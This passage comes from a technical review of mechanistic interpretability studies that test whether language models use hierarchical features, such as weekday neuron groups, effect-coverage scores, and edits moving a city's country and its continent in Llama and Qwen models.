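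Zhang and colleagues claim "causal sufficiency" and leave necessity on natural prompts to later work. Their claim holds in the sense that adding the direction changes the output. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, in which the values a feature takes on natural inputs must carry the difference in behaviour. It tested published latents that steer models when added at about twice the activation's normal length. Setting those latents to values observed on other natural inputs transferred little of the behaviour. By that standard, the Pythia injections show that the family direction can control the parent's logit, but not whether the direction is sufficient or whether the model uses it.

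A necessity test would follow the design in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studied a direction linked to answers that "derail". Projecting out this direction at all 80 layers of a model cut derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Projecting out a random direction, a weak control, left 19 and 23 derailed answers. The equivalent test in Pythia would remove the parent direction at every layer from layer 6 onwards on ordinary sentences about fruit, use length-matched random removals as the control, and score both "fruit" and the contrasts between fruits.

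## Weekday neurons: whether a parent's effect covers its children's

The Pythia injections showed how parent and child directions move the parent category's logit, but not how they move the differences between children. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) measured both kinds of effect in one family, the days of the week, then tested many more families with a coarser measure. Their edits change groups of neurons instead of directions in the residual stream.

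### Features as groups of neurons

An MLP layer takes a residual stream vector h and computes the activations of thousands of neurons, which determine what the layer adds back:

a = σ(W_K h)

output = W_V a = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Neuron i always writes the same vector v_i, a column of W_V, scaled by its activation a_i. Shafran and colleagues record a for many tokens, place these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and approximate it by a product of two smaller matrices:

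A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a pattern of positive and negative weights over the neurons. Y contains the amount of each feature in each token. This is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) because only one of the two factors, Y, has to be nonnegative. The procedure keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each feature (5% in GPT-2 Small), so each feature involves only a small group of neurons. Multiplying the feature by W_V gives the direction that this group adds to the residual stream.

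*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced SNMF as a relaxed form of k-means clustering. K-means assigns each data point to one cluster and represents the point by that cluster's average. SNMF lets a point belong to several clusters in any nonnegative amounts.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, steering with SNMF features moved generated text towards the intended concept more effectively than steering with SAE latents. But these factorisations had at most a few hundred features, and Barez and colleagues note that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

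SNMF uses the network's own neurons but, like an SAE, doesn't capture their effect on later computation. The matrix A depends on the earlier layers and on W_K, but not on W_V or anything after it. Two networks that differ only in W_V, their neurons' output weights, would therefore give the same tree, as networks A and B did.

### Factorising the features again

To get a hierarchy, Shafran and colleagues factorise the features themselves. If Z₀ contains the first set of features, they approximate it by

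Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁

where Z₁ has fewer columns. Every feature in Z₀ is then approximately a nonnegative sum of the broader features in Z₁. They repeat the step with smaller and smaller numbers of features, for example 400, 200, 100 and 50, and draw a link wherever the coefficient in Y is large enough. A final round of training adjusts all levels together so that their product reconstructs A better.

In an example with three neurons, one is active for every day, one only for Monday and one only for Tuesday. The Monday feature is (2, 1, 0) and the Tuesday feature is (2, 0, 1). If the second factorisation has room for only one parent feature and gives both days a coefficient of 1, the best parent is the average of its two children, (2, 0.5, 0.5). This parent contains half of each day's own neuron as well as the shared neuron at full strength.

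Shafran and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-2 Small, using about 200 sentences on days, months and other units of time, all written by a language model. The resulting tree has features for single days at the bottom. Above them is a feature that responds to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend", and higher up is one for days of the week in general. They label each feature by the texts that activate it most strongly, so the tree alone is evidence only of when features activate. The factorisation also has many local optima, so a different random start may produce different features.

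They then counted how many of their strongest neurons each pair of day features shares. All seven days share a core group of neurons, while randomly chosen other features overlap very little with the day features. Saturday and Sunday share more neurons with each other than with the five working days. Each day also has some neurons that no other day shares.

### Amplifying shared and exclusive neurons

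The intervention used GPT-2 Large, a bigger model of the same family. Shafran and colleagues gave it the prompt "I think that", which is unrelated to weekdays. They amplified either the core neurons shared by the features for all seven days or the exclusive neurons of one day, and recorded how the logit of each day's name changed.

| Neurons amplified | That day's logit | Logits of the other six days | Average over all seven |
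|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 | −2.3 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 | −2.3 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 | −0.7 |

Amplifying the core neurons raised every day's logit, by between 4.7 (Sunday) and 6.0 (Friday). Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions were between neighbouring days: Thursday's neurons raised Wednesday's logit by 0.6, and Saturday's raised Sunday's by 0.7. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 arranges the days in a circle, but being neighbours does not explain the exceptions well, because Wednesday's neurons lowered Thursday's logit by 2.7.

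The core neurons raise all seven weekdays, while the exclusive neurons single out one day, such as Tuesday. A network with only a general "weekday" direction would lack the exclusive group, and a network with seven unrelated day features would lack the core group. A parent effect alone, as in Pythia, is compatible with a network that has only the general direction or with one that reads whole child directions. The core neurons act like the shared component v in the fruit example, and the exclusive neurons act like the child residuals. Because the two edits change separate sets of neurons, the experiment avoids the main weakness of the Pythia comparison, which is that the parent and child directions may overlap.

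The results fit the first two predictions for a network that uses its hierarchy well but not completely. The core edit changes the contrast between Friday and Sunday by 1.3, which is small compared with the average rise of 5.5 but still multiplies the odds between those two words by 3.7. The exclusive edits change the contrasts as predicted, with each day gaining between 2.7 and 5.6 relative to the average of the other six. A child residual should also leave the shared level roughly unchanged, but the neurons for Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday lower the average across days by about two.

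That drop may not be specific to days, because the published results cover only the seven day names. Adding the same amount to every logit in the vocabulary changes no probabilities, and edits to the residual stream can easily cause such a shift. If the drop of 2.7 applied to all words, Tuesday's neurons would favour "Tuesday" without specifically suppressing the other days. The problem is more serious for the core result, since a general shift would also produce a nearly equal rise in all seven logits. The logits of other words, such as "January" or "table", would show whether these changes are specific to days.

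Another useful control would be to amplify a random group of neurons of the same size and strength, but Shafran and colleagues did not include it. The exclusive groups partly serve as controls for one another, and amplifying each day's group raised that day the most. If the day that rose most had been random for each group, all seven would have matched about once in 820,000 attempts. The evidence for day-specific neurons is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the core is specific to weekdays.

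The experiment also used a single prompt, and its description gives neither the layer nor the strength of the amplification. The experiment tested only sufficiency. A necessity test would silence the core neurons in sentences such as "The day after Monday is" and check whether all the day names become less likely while "Tuesday" keeps its lead over the others. The experiment did not test the middle of the tree either. Neurons that only Saturday and Sunday share belong to neither the core nor the exclusive groups, and amplifying them should make both days more likely.

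### Does the parent promote its children's words?

Seven weekdays are one family, and one that Shafran and colleagues picked because earlier work had found clear structure in it. For a broader test, they automated the whole procedure:

1. GPT-4o supplied 50 random nouns, such as "car".
2. For each noun, they looked up related concepts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write five sentences for each related concept. This gave 873 sentences.
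3. They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and factorised the MLP activations into 500 features, then those features into 200 broader ones.
4. A lower feature counted as the child of a broader one if it supplied at least 2.5% of the broader feature's total weight. An even split over 500 features would give each 0.2%. Only parents with at least two children entered the test.
5. On 20 fixed prompts, they intervened on each parent and each child separately and ranked all tokens by how much their logits rose.
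6. They pooled the ten tokens that each child raised most and counted how many were among the 50 that the parent raised most.

They call the resulting score coverage, but *effect coverage* is a clearer name because it distinguishes the score from activation coverage:

effect coverage = (pooled top-10 tokens of the children that are in the parent's top 50) / (all pooled top-10 tokens of the children)

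If three children's lists contain 30 different tokens in total and 15 of these are in the parent's top 50, effect coverage is 0.5. As a baseline, Shafran and colleagues paired parents with randomly chosen lower features.

| Average over parents | Llama-3.1-8B, 93 parents | Random pairs | Gemma-2-2B, 67 parents | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect coverage | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Effect coverage, one child at a time | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
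| Diversity of the children's lists | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Parents thus promote a large share of the words that their children promote, while random features promote hardly any of them. The scores vary widely between parents, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Some of this variation may come from the number of children each parent has. The parent's list holds only 50 words, so a parent with ten children whose lists share no words cannot score above 0.5, while a parent with up to five children can reach 1. The 2.5% rule allows up to 40 children per parent, and the results do not include the actual numbers.

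The second row of the table is meant to show that the coverage does not come from a single child in each family, but it cannot show this when the children's lists barely overlap. For example, if two children have separate lists of ten tokens and the parent covers all of one list and none of the other, its effect coverage is 10/20 = 0.5, and the average over the children is also (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The two figures always agree when the lists are separate and equally long. The score of the worst-covered child in each family would be more informative.

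Diversity is one minus the share of the pooled tokens that appear in every child's list. Shafran and colleagues take the value of 0.99 as a sign that the children specialise. It also suggests that most of these families do not work like the weekdays. The whole Monday and Tuesday features both include the core neurons, which raise all seven day names, so amplifying either feature should put several other days in its top ten, and the two lists should overlap a lot. In the wider test, siblings have almost no top-ten tokens in common.

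The children could still share a component if each had ten words of its own, such as "apple", "Apple" and "apples", that rose more than any shared words. Otherwise, the parent raises words specific to each child while the children raise no words in common, which is what we would expect if the parent were a blend of separate features.

### How much coverage follows from the method

Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies are properties of the MLP's activation space, "not artifacts of the SNMF decomposition". The random baseline does not support that conclusion, because real parents differ from random ones in two respects. They may have a meaning in common with their children, and they also contain them. Ding and colleagues' update rule for the first factor shows the second point directly. Applied to the second factorisation, it reads

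Z₁ = Z₀Y₁ᵀ(Y₁Y₁ᵀ)⁻¹

so every parent is a weighted sum of the features below it. Deleting small weights and retraining all the levels together makes this relation approximate. But the 2.5% rule then selects as children precisely the features that contribute most to the parent.

If the rest of the network responds almost linearly, the effects add up in the same proportions:

effect of parent = w₁ × (effect of child 1) + w₂ × (effect of child 2) + …

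Near-linearity is plausible because Ma, Mei and Sala found that the effects of removing SAE latents often nearly add up, although amplifying groups of neurons may differ. If the effects are nearly linear, the parent will tend to raise any token that one child raises strongly, whether or not the children are related.

A rough calculation shows how much coverage unrelated children could produce. If each child changes the logits of 256,000 tokens, about the size of Gemma's vocabulary, by independent, normally distributed amounts, the top 50 tokens of an equal blend of two children include about 21% of the children's top-ten tokens. For a blend of three, the figure is about 9%, and for a random feature it is 0.02%. Real features often affect a few tokens strongly and most tokens very little. In the extreme case where each child raises ten tokens of its own and leaves the rest unchanged, the top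 50 of an equal blend of up to five unrelated children include all of the raised tokens, for a score of 1.

The observed averages of 0.37 and 0.46 lie between these extremes. They are too high for equal blends of random effects but typical of blends of features whose effects are concentrated on a few words. The missing control, which would show which case applies, is to run the same test in the same network on artificial parents. Each artificial parent would match a real one, combining the same number of unrelated lower features with the same weights and scaling the result to the same length. If the artificial parents also scored about 0.4, mixing would explain the published coverage. A much lower score would show that the real children belong together in a way that the later layers respond to.

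Another test would run the second factorisation without one child, such as the Thursday feature, and check whether the resulting weekday parent still raises "Thursday". If the parent were only a blend of the other six days, it would not be expected to do so unless those days' features already raise "Thursday" through shared neurons. This is similar to testing a fruit direction on fruits that were left out of the average.

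Neither control would make effect coverage a full test of hierarchical use. The score measures whether a parent raises its children's words, but not whether it preserves the differences between them. A parent that raised every "Monday" word by 9 and every "Tuesday" word by 3 could have perfect coverage and still be mostly a Monday feature. The weekday experiment measured those differences for the intersection of the day features, but no experiment in the paper measured them for the parents that the factorisation learns.

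*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, also divides activations into a broad and a narrow part. Its method splits the residual stream's activation space into regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation around it. For a region of Llama-3.1-8B devoted to genres, moving the activation towards the centre promoted "thriller", "horror", "sitcom" and "romance". Adding single directions from that region promoted narrower groups, such as "detective", "espionage" and "spy". These are selected examples, and the centre is close to an average of the region's activations, so it should promote a mixture of what those activations promote.

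One of the paper's benchmarks on Gemma-2-2B tests whether editing an activation can change a single attribute of a place, such as its continent, language or country. Using only the centres worked as well as using the centres and local directions together, with accuracies of 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. On a multiple-choice task where the edit had to change the position of the answer, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions. The local directions therefore carry information that the network uses, but the split between centres and local directions does not follow the levels of a hierarchy, since continent and country are both in the centres.

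### Parts and kinds

Another problem with the coverage test is that it leaves out IsA, the ConceptNet relation between a child such as *apple* and its parent *fruit*. Shen and Kejriwal (2020), in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, reproduce the definition of IsA as "every A is a B". Shafran and colleagues instead list HasA, PartOf, SubstanceOf and MemberOf for the test, and their example is a tyre, which is part of a car but not a kind of car. *Topological properties and organizing principles of semantic networks* (2023) illustrates the difference with a gearshift, which is part of a car, and a car, which is a vehicle.

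Another appendix of the paper describes a dataset of the same size and names the relations HasA, PartOf and "TypeOf", so some of the material may concern kinds. The relations determine only which sentences enter the dataset, while the links come from the factorisation. The coverage results do not separate links between kinds from other links. Many of the links probably join a thing to its parts or its topic.

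A high score may therefore reflect association rather than hierarchy. Texts about tyres are often about cars, so a network may well promote car words when it processes *tyre*, and a feature for the whole topic would cover both. That association can be real and useful to the network even if no part of it treats *tyre* as a special case of *car*. Even the weekdays are ambiguous, because Monday is both a kind of day and a part of the week, and neurons that promote all seven names fit either description.

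Repeated factorisation has no bias towards hierarchies in which each child is a kind of its parent. *A deep matrix factorization method for learning attribute representations* (Trigeorgis, Bousmalis and colleagues, 2015) describes a related method that factorises the coefficients again instead of the features. In its illustration with photographs of faces, successive levels group the images by pose, facial expression and person, but a person is not a kind of expression. Shafran and colleagues' published trees, which they selected by hand from a larger pool, include sensible families for dining and music, but also one whose members have similar grammar and unrelated meanings.

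To adapt the test to kinds, researchers would start from IsA pairs such as *car* and *vehicle* and record the relation behind each link. They would then split every family into core and exclusive neurons, as in the weekday experiment, and report the two effects separately for kinds, parts and loose associations.

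## Changing an entity's direct category and checking the higher ones

Factorised features left open whether a parent's effect is more than a blend of its children's effects. Sakata and colleagues instead change the direct category of a single entity, for example moving Tokyo from Japan to France, and then ask the model about higher categories such as the continent. The edit targets only the country. If the continent changes exactly when it should, the network may be treating country and continent as levels of one hierarchy.

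### Directions from the network's own computation

The edit requires a direction for each parent category, such as *located in France*. Sakata and colleagues derive these directions from how the network maps a city to its country, a method they call Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE). A researcher could also find a direction by averaging the activations of French cities or training a classifier to separate them from other cities, but both methods use only activations.

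LHE builds on a finding by Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. When a model completes "Tokyo is in the country of", it computes an activation o for the answer from the activation s at the last token of "Tokyo". That computation is nonlinear, but for many relations a linear formula approximates it:

o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W is a Jacobian, so each entry gives the change in one entry of o per unit change in one entry of s. Hernandez and colleagues averaged it over eight examples of each relation. For almost half of the 47 relations, the formula predicted the first token of the model's answer for more than 60% of new subjects. For others, such as the CEO of a company, it predicted the model's answers less well.

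Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, ran the formula backwards to get directions. They took the answer activation for "France" and calculated which subject activation would produce it:

v_France = average of W†(o_France − b), scaled to length one

W† is a low-rank inverse of W that keeps only the directions of s that affect the output most. A full inverse would make poor edits because it can put most of the change into directions that barely affect the output. Suppose W doubles any change along one direction of s and shrinks any change along another to a hundredth of its size. To move the two corresponding outputs by 1 and 0.1, the full inverse changes s by 0.5 along the first direction and 10 along the second. The low-rank inverse makes only the first change.

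Sakata and colleagues apply this method to whole hierarchies in five domains: locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. They estimate a separate map for each pair of adjacent levels in each domain, such as city to country or country to region, which gives 12 maps. The models are Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Depending on the model, the inverse keeps 128 to 256 directions of an activation space with 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions.

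To move Tokyo from Japan to France, they edit the activation h at its last token in every layer:

h → h + β‖h‖(v_France − v_Japan)

The strength β is between 0.085 and 0.125. The model answers at the end of the prompt, several tokens after "Tokyo", so attention has to carry the added vector's effect to that position. In the Pythia experiment, by contrast, the added vector could have reached the output by staying in the residual stream.

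### Decoding and steering

Sakata and colleagues score the directions in two ways. In the decoding test, they take an entity from a held-out part of the hierarchy and check whether its activation has the largest dot product with its true parent's direction. In the steering test, they apply the edit and count a success if the new parent's label becomes more probable than the old one's. They also measure side effects by applying the same edit to entities with a third parent, such as Brazilian cities, and counting how often the model stops giving the right answer.

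The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five domains. The SVM (support vector machine) is a standard linear classifier.

| Source of the directions | Decoding | Steering | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHE | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SVM trained on activations | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Averages of activations | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Random directions of the same length | – | 0.0014 | – |

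The random control shows that a general disturbance of the activation almost never produces the intended parent. The other rows compare directions taken from the computation with directions taken from activations. A small example shows why directions from the computation might steer better. Suppose French and Japanese cities differ by 1 in a feature that later layers use to name the country, and by 2 in a feature that those layers ignore. The difference between the average activations is then (1, 2). When this difference is scaled to length one, its component along the feature those layers use is only 0.45. The Jacobian is zero for the ignored feature, so LHE gives the direction (1, 0), and an edit of the same length has more than twice the effect.

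Classifiers have a different problem, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. The weights w that best separate two classes are not the direction along which the classes differ, because a classifier can put weight on an unrelated feature just to cancel noise in another. Adding w to an activation then changes the unrelated feature too. Multiplying w by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the direction along which the classes differ.

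*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) more directly supports using the network's computation to choose probe directions. It restricts linear probes to the activation directions that most affect later processing. These probes steered text much better than ordinary ones, especially in early and middle layers, and their median classification accuracy was only slightly lower (90.4% versus 93.8%).

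LHE's advantage varies with the setting. With Llama2-7B and a wider range of relations, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu found the same order but smaller gaps, with steering scores of 0.78 for the Jacobian method, 0.69 for an SVM and 0.55 for averages. The form of the question also matters. Sakata and colleagues used multiple-choice prompts in their main experiments, but when they used plain sentences such as "Tokyo is part of", steering scores in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.80 for LHE, 0.63 for the SVM and 0.55 for averages. So directions taken from activations do steer the model, and their effect is stronger than the 0.16 in the table suggests.

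Comparing methods at a single edit strength can also favour one of them. Sakata and colleagues chose the strength, β, using LHE's scores on development data, and the low side effects of edits using the averages suggest that those edits were weaker. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* avoids this problem by comparing directions at strengths that change the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The SVM allows a rough comparison of this kind because its side effects nearly equal LHE's, and LHE still steers better by 0.21.

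Each of these scores covers only one parent–child relation, so a network could get the same results by storing "Japan" as a plain fact about Tokyo, without using any hierarchy.

### Models and domains

In the largest model, Qwen3 14B, decoding is almost as good as in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering is much worse. The averages over the domains are 0.74 and 0.35, and the domains differ widely.

| Domain, Qwen3 14B | Decoding | Steering |
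|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Locations | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Persons | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Research topics | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Organisms | 0.76 | 0.12 |

Persons are easier to decode than locations, but their steering scores are only about half as high. A method that decodes better can also steer worse. In this model, the SVM scores higher than averages on decoding (0.58 compared with 0.46) but lower on steering (0.23 compared with 0.31). LHE's steering score of 0.35 is only slightly higher than that of averages, so its steering advantage varies between models.

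Low steering scores are weak evidence that a model doesn't use its hierarchy, because the scores also depend on the prompt and, even more, on which layers are edited. In Qwen3 8B, prompting with plain sentences raised the steering score for organisms from 0.41 to 0.63. When Sakata and colleagues restricted the edit in Llama 3.1 8B to layers 1–10, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.40. It fell to 0.04 for layers 12–21 and to 0.002 for layers 21–30. By the middle layers, the network has probably copied the relevant information from the entity's position to other positions, as Gemma-2-2B does with first letters.

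Steering also falls sharply when the directions come from another domain. Sakata and colleagues estimated a map on one domain and used it to get directions in another. Decoding often stayed fairly good, but steering dropped, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. They also tried sharing maps more widely in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Maps | Decoding | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 0.66 | 0.36 |
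| One per level, shared across domains | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| One per domain, shared across levels | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| One per domain and level | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Most of the gain in steering comes from using separate maps for different domains rather than for different levels. This counts against the network using the same operation to move up one level from Tokyo as from a panther. The evidence is not conclusive, because the training examples for the shared maps included some that the model answers wrongly, and a single map still steers far better than a random direction. Sakata and colleagues also find that the parent directions of different domains form similarly shaped clouds of points. Like the output-layer geometry that Park and colleagues measured, this describes how the directions are arranged, not how later layers use them.

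### Tokyo in China and Tokyo in France

The main test edits only the entity's direct parent, then queries the network about every level above the entity. Replacing Japan with China should leave the region and continent unchanged, while replacing it with France should change both.

| Question about Tokyo | No edit | Japan → China | Japan → France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | China | France |
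| Region | Eastern Asia | Eastern Asia | Western Europe |
| Continent | Asia | Asia | Europe |

Sakata and colleagues ask the three questions in separate prompts. To indicate the level in question, each prompt starts with eight solved examples that pair places with their countries, regions or continents. When the answer should change, the edit succeeds if the new label scores higher than the original one. When the answer should stay the same, the original label must still score higher than all the other options.

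The next table gives the success rates for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B. "Changed" and "kept" describe the edit's intended effect.

| New country lies in | Method | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same region | LHE | 0.42 changed | 0.85 kept | 0.85 kept |
| | Averages | 0.29 changed | 0.87 kept | 0.87 kept |
| Another region of the same continent | LHE | 0.32 changed | 0.55 changed | 0.85 kept |
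| | Averages | 0.12 changed | 0.31 changed | 0.86 kept |
| Another continent | LHE | 0.30 changed | 0.56 changed | 0.63 changed |
| | Averages | 0.12 changed | 0.28 changed | 0.35 changed |

In one successful case, the edit moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then scored "Morocco" above "Israel", "Northern Africa" above "Western Asia" and "Africa" above "Asia". Without an edit, the new label scores higher than the original at most 23% of the time for any model, domain and level, so the changes are mostly due to the edit.

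Tokyo is a part of Japan rather than a kind of Japan, so the location test has the same ambiguity as the car and tyre pairs. The organism hierarchy consists of kinds, such as panther, carnivore and mammal, and the edits in Llama 3.1 8B worked better on it. The test used 55 organisms. When both levels had to change, the direct parent changed in 84% of cases and the next level in 98%. When only the direct parent had to change, it did so in 85% of cases, and the next level stayed the same in 96%. But for 250 research topics, the direct parent changed in at most 8% of cases.

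### Preservation without change

An edit that does nothing preserves every answer the model had right. This is why averages of activations have the best preservation scores for locations and the worst scores wherever an answer should change. In the unedited models, the preservation score ranges from 0.59 to 1.00 across models, domains and levels. A preservation score of 0.85 therefore means little without knowing whether the same edit changed the country.

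Weak edits are common even with LHE. Across all domains in Llama 3.1 8B, 1,400 of the 4,035 answers that should have changed did. In 83% of the failures, the model's first choice was still the original label, for example keeping Tokyo in Japan rather than moving it to the wrong country.

The published rates still set a lower limit on joint success. When the new country was in the same region, LHE changed the country for 42% of places and kept the region for 85%. Both must have happened for at least 27% of places, since 0.42 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.27. The edit therefore kept the region for at least 64% of the places whose country it changed (0.27 / 0.42). Reporting how often the region was kept among only those places would give the exact figure and stop edits that change nothing from scoring well.

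Another remedy is to use equal numbers of trials in which the answer should change and trials in which it should not. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, does this in its test on the country, continent and language of cities, so an edit with no effect scores about 50%.

### Continents that change without the country

In the last LHE row of the results, where the new country lies on another continent, the edit surprisingly changes the country for only 30% of places but the region for 56% and the continent for 63%. For at least 33% of places, the continent must have changed without the country changing. The pattern is stronger in Qwen3 14B, where the rates are 2%, 45% and 51%. For persons in that model, the edit never changes the direct parent but changes the next level in 57% of cases.

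If the network inferred the continent from the country, the continent should rarely change while the country stays the same. The rates are not strictly comparable, since an edit may shift the model between continents more easily than between countries. But the pattern suggests that the edit affects the continent independently of the country.

One such route exists if each country direction contains a continental part, as the apple direction contains a fruit part. For example:

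v_Japan = 0.8 Asia + 0.6 j

v_China = 0.8 Asia + 0.6 c

v_France = 0.8 Europe + 0.6 f

where all the components are perpendicular and have length one. The two edits are then

v_China − v_Japan = 0.6(c − j)

v_France − v_Japan = 0.8(Europe − Asia) + 0.6(f − j)

The Asian part cancels in the first edit, so the continent stays the same. The second edit replaces Asia with Europe directly. A later layer that reads only the continental part would produce both expected results without using the country.

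The sum also explains why continents change more easily than countries. Let Tokyo's activation be Asia + j, and let t be the strength of the edit. The European part exceeds the Asian part when 0.8t > 1 − 0.8t, that is, when t > 0.625. The French part exceeds the Japanese part only when t > 0.833. Between these values, the model would place Tokyo in both Europe and Japan.

The country directions in Llama 3.1 8B seem to have a continental part. When Sakata and colleagues plotted the location directions along their principal components, the directions for African places clustered together, as did those for Asian places. The map from city to country may well produce this part, because the answer activations for "France" and "Germany" are probably similar.

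On this account, the results would still be evidence that the network uses something hierarchical, a component that European countries share and that affects answers about the continent, but they would not show that the network follows a link from France to Europe. Sakata and colleagues write that the aggregate results do not establish that the edit rewrites a complete tree for any single entity, or that its effect passes upwards through each level in turn. They leave the internal mechanism to future work.

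They also note that their method is a linear approximation, and that the network may represent hierarchies in nonlinear ways too. They include only hierarchies in which each item has a single parent, while many real concepts have several. Success varies so much between models and domains that they do not claim hierarchical knowledge is editable in general.

### Removing the continental part from the edit

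An orthogonalised edit would distinguish the two routes. The researcher first estimates region and continent directions at the city's position, using questions about regions and continents and leaving out all French and Japanese cities. Let P be the projection onto the space that these directions span. The edit Δ = v_France − v_Japan then splits into two parts:

Δ_upper = PΔ

Δ_own = Δ − PΔ

In the example above, Δ_upper is 0.8(Europe − Asia) and Δ_own is 0.6(f − j). The result of applying each part alone depends on how the network finds the continent.

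| Edit on Tokyo | Network reads the continent separately | Network derives the continent from the country |
|---|---|---|
| Full edit | France, Europe | France, Europe |
| Δ_own only | France, Asia | France, Europe |
| Δ_upper only | Japan, Europe | Japan, Asia |

The published experiment corresponds to the first row, where the two columns match. A network could also use both routes. Δ_own would then change the continent for only some cities, or shift the continent's logit only part of the way.

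As with the child residuals, the researcher should test Δ_own both at its natural length and at the length of the full edit, and count only the cities that moved to France. As a control, the researcher could remove an equally long random part of Δ instead of the continental part. If the projection misses some of the European content, Δ_own will change the continent even in a network that reads the continent separately.

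Three studies come close to this test, though they find the country and continent parts of an activation by training instead of calculating them by projection. They use distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that exchanging its contents between two inputs produces a chosen output. For example, the researcher replaces the part of Paris's activation that lies in the subspace with the same part of Tokyo's, and training adjusts the subspace until the model outputs Japan as Paris's country.

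In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this on cities in Llama2-7B. When they edited a subspace trained only to change a city's country, the country changed in 84% of cases for new cities, but the city's other attributes (continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone) kept their values in only 30%. When they also trained the subspace to leave those attributes alone, the country changed in 66% of cases and the other attributes kept their values in 83%. So an edit chosen only for its effect on the country tends to change other attributes too, and the same may be true of LHE's edits. Much of this side effect is avoidable, so the network does not derive all of those attributes from the country at that point.

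*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tests only country and continent. Swapping the country subspace in layer 1 gave the new country in 94% of cases and kept the old continent in 93%. Swapping the continent subspace gave the new continent in 94% and kept the old country in 99%. These results match the first column of the table, where the network reads the continent separately. However, the experiment used the same 40 cities for training and testing, and the country subspace took up 76% of the activation's dimensions, so the training could have fitted the individual cities instead of finding a general division between country and continent.

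The separation is less clean in larger models. At the best layer, the same method scored 85% for continent and 67% for country in Gemma 2 on *MIB*'s balanced test, and 83% and 64% in Llama 3.1. The country scores matter most here because Δ_own has to change the country without changing the continent, and they are not far above the 50% that an edit with no effect would get.

Changing an entity's category should also change its properties, not only its ancestors. *TAXI* (2024) edits the weights of Llama-2 to change a subject's category and checks whether the properties implied by that category change too. Two of the editing methods had some success, but people were almost twice as accurate on the same task. A corresponding test for activation edits would move an animal into the category *bird* and check whether the model then predicts that it has feathers, and whether it still does after the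 researcher removes any feather component from the edit.

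## Dictionaries trained to be hierarchical: what their intervention results show

Sakata and colleagues edited relations they had chosen in advance, such as the one between a city and its country. Several recent SAEs instead learn parent–child links during training, sometimes thousands of them. Each link has a parent direction and a child direction, so researchers could test it by intervention. The published interventions for the five designs below edit latents but don't test the links between them.

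### What each design puts into a child latent

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* introduced an SAE that is trained to reconstruct each activation several times, using more of its latents each time. The version for Gemma-2-2B uses the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and then all 65,536, and training minimises the sum of the five errors. Early latents tend to be broad because they must reconstruct the whole activation without the later ones, which add detail. The ordering does not determine which early latent is the parent of which later one, so researchers infer these links after training.

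*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the H-SAE, which builds the links into its architecture. Each top-level latent has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 sub-latents, which runs only when that latent is active and keeps only the strongest sub-latent. The design follows the output-layer geometry of Park and colleagues, in which the vector for *corgi* is the sum of a *dog* vector and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

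Tree SAE, by Cao and colleagues, also turns off a child feature when its parent is inactive. Each level must reconstruct the activation together with the levels above it, which pushes the parent and child directions to jointly represent the child's concept. When a child stops firing, the training procedure can move it to a parent with a larger remaining error.

In these three designs, the reconstruction adds the child's contribution to the parent's, so the child latent only has to supply detail. In the other two, parent and child usually belong to separate dictionaries that each reconstruct the whole activation, so the child can repeat the parent's content.

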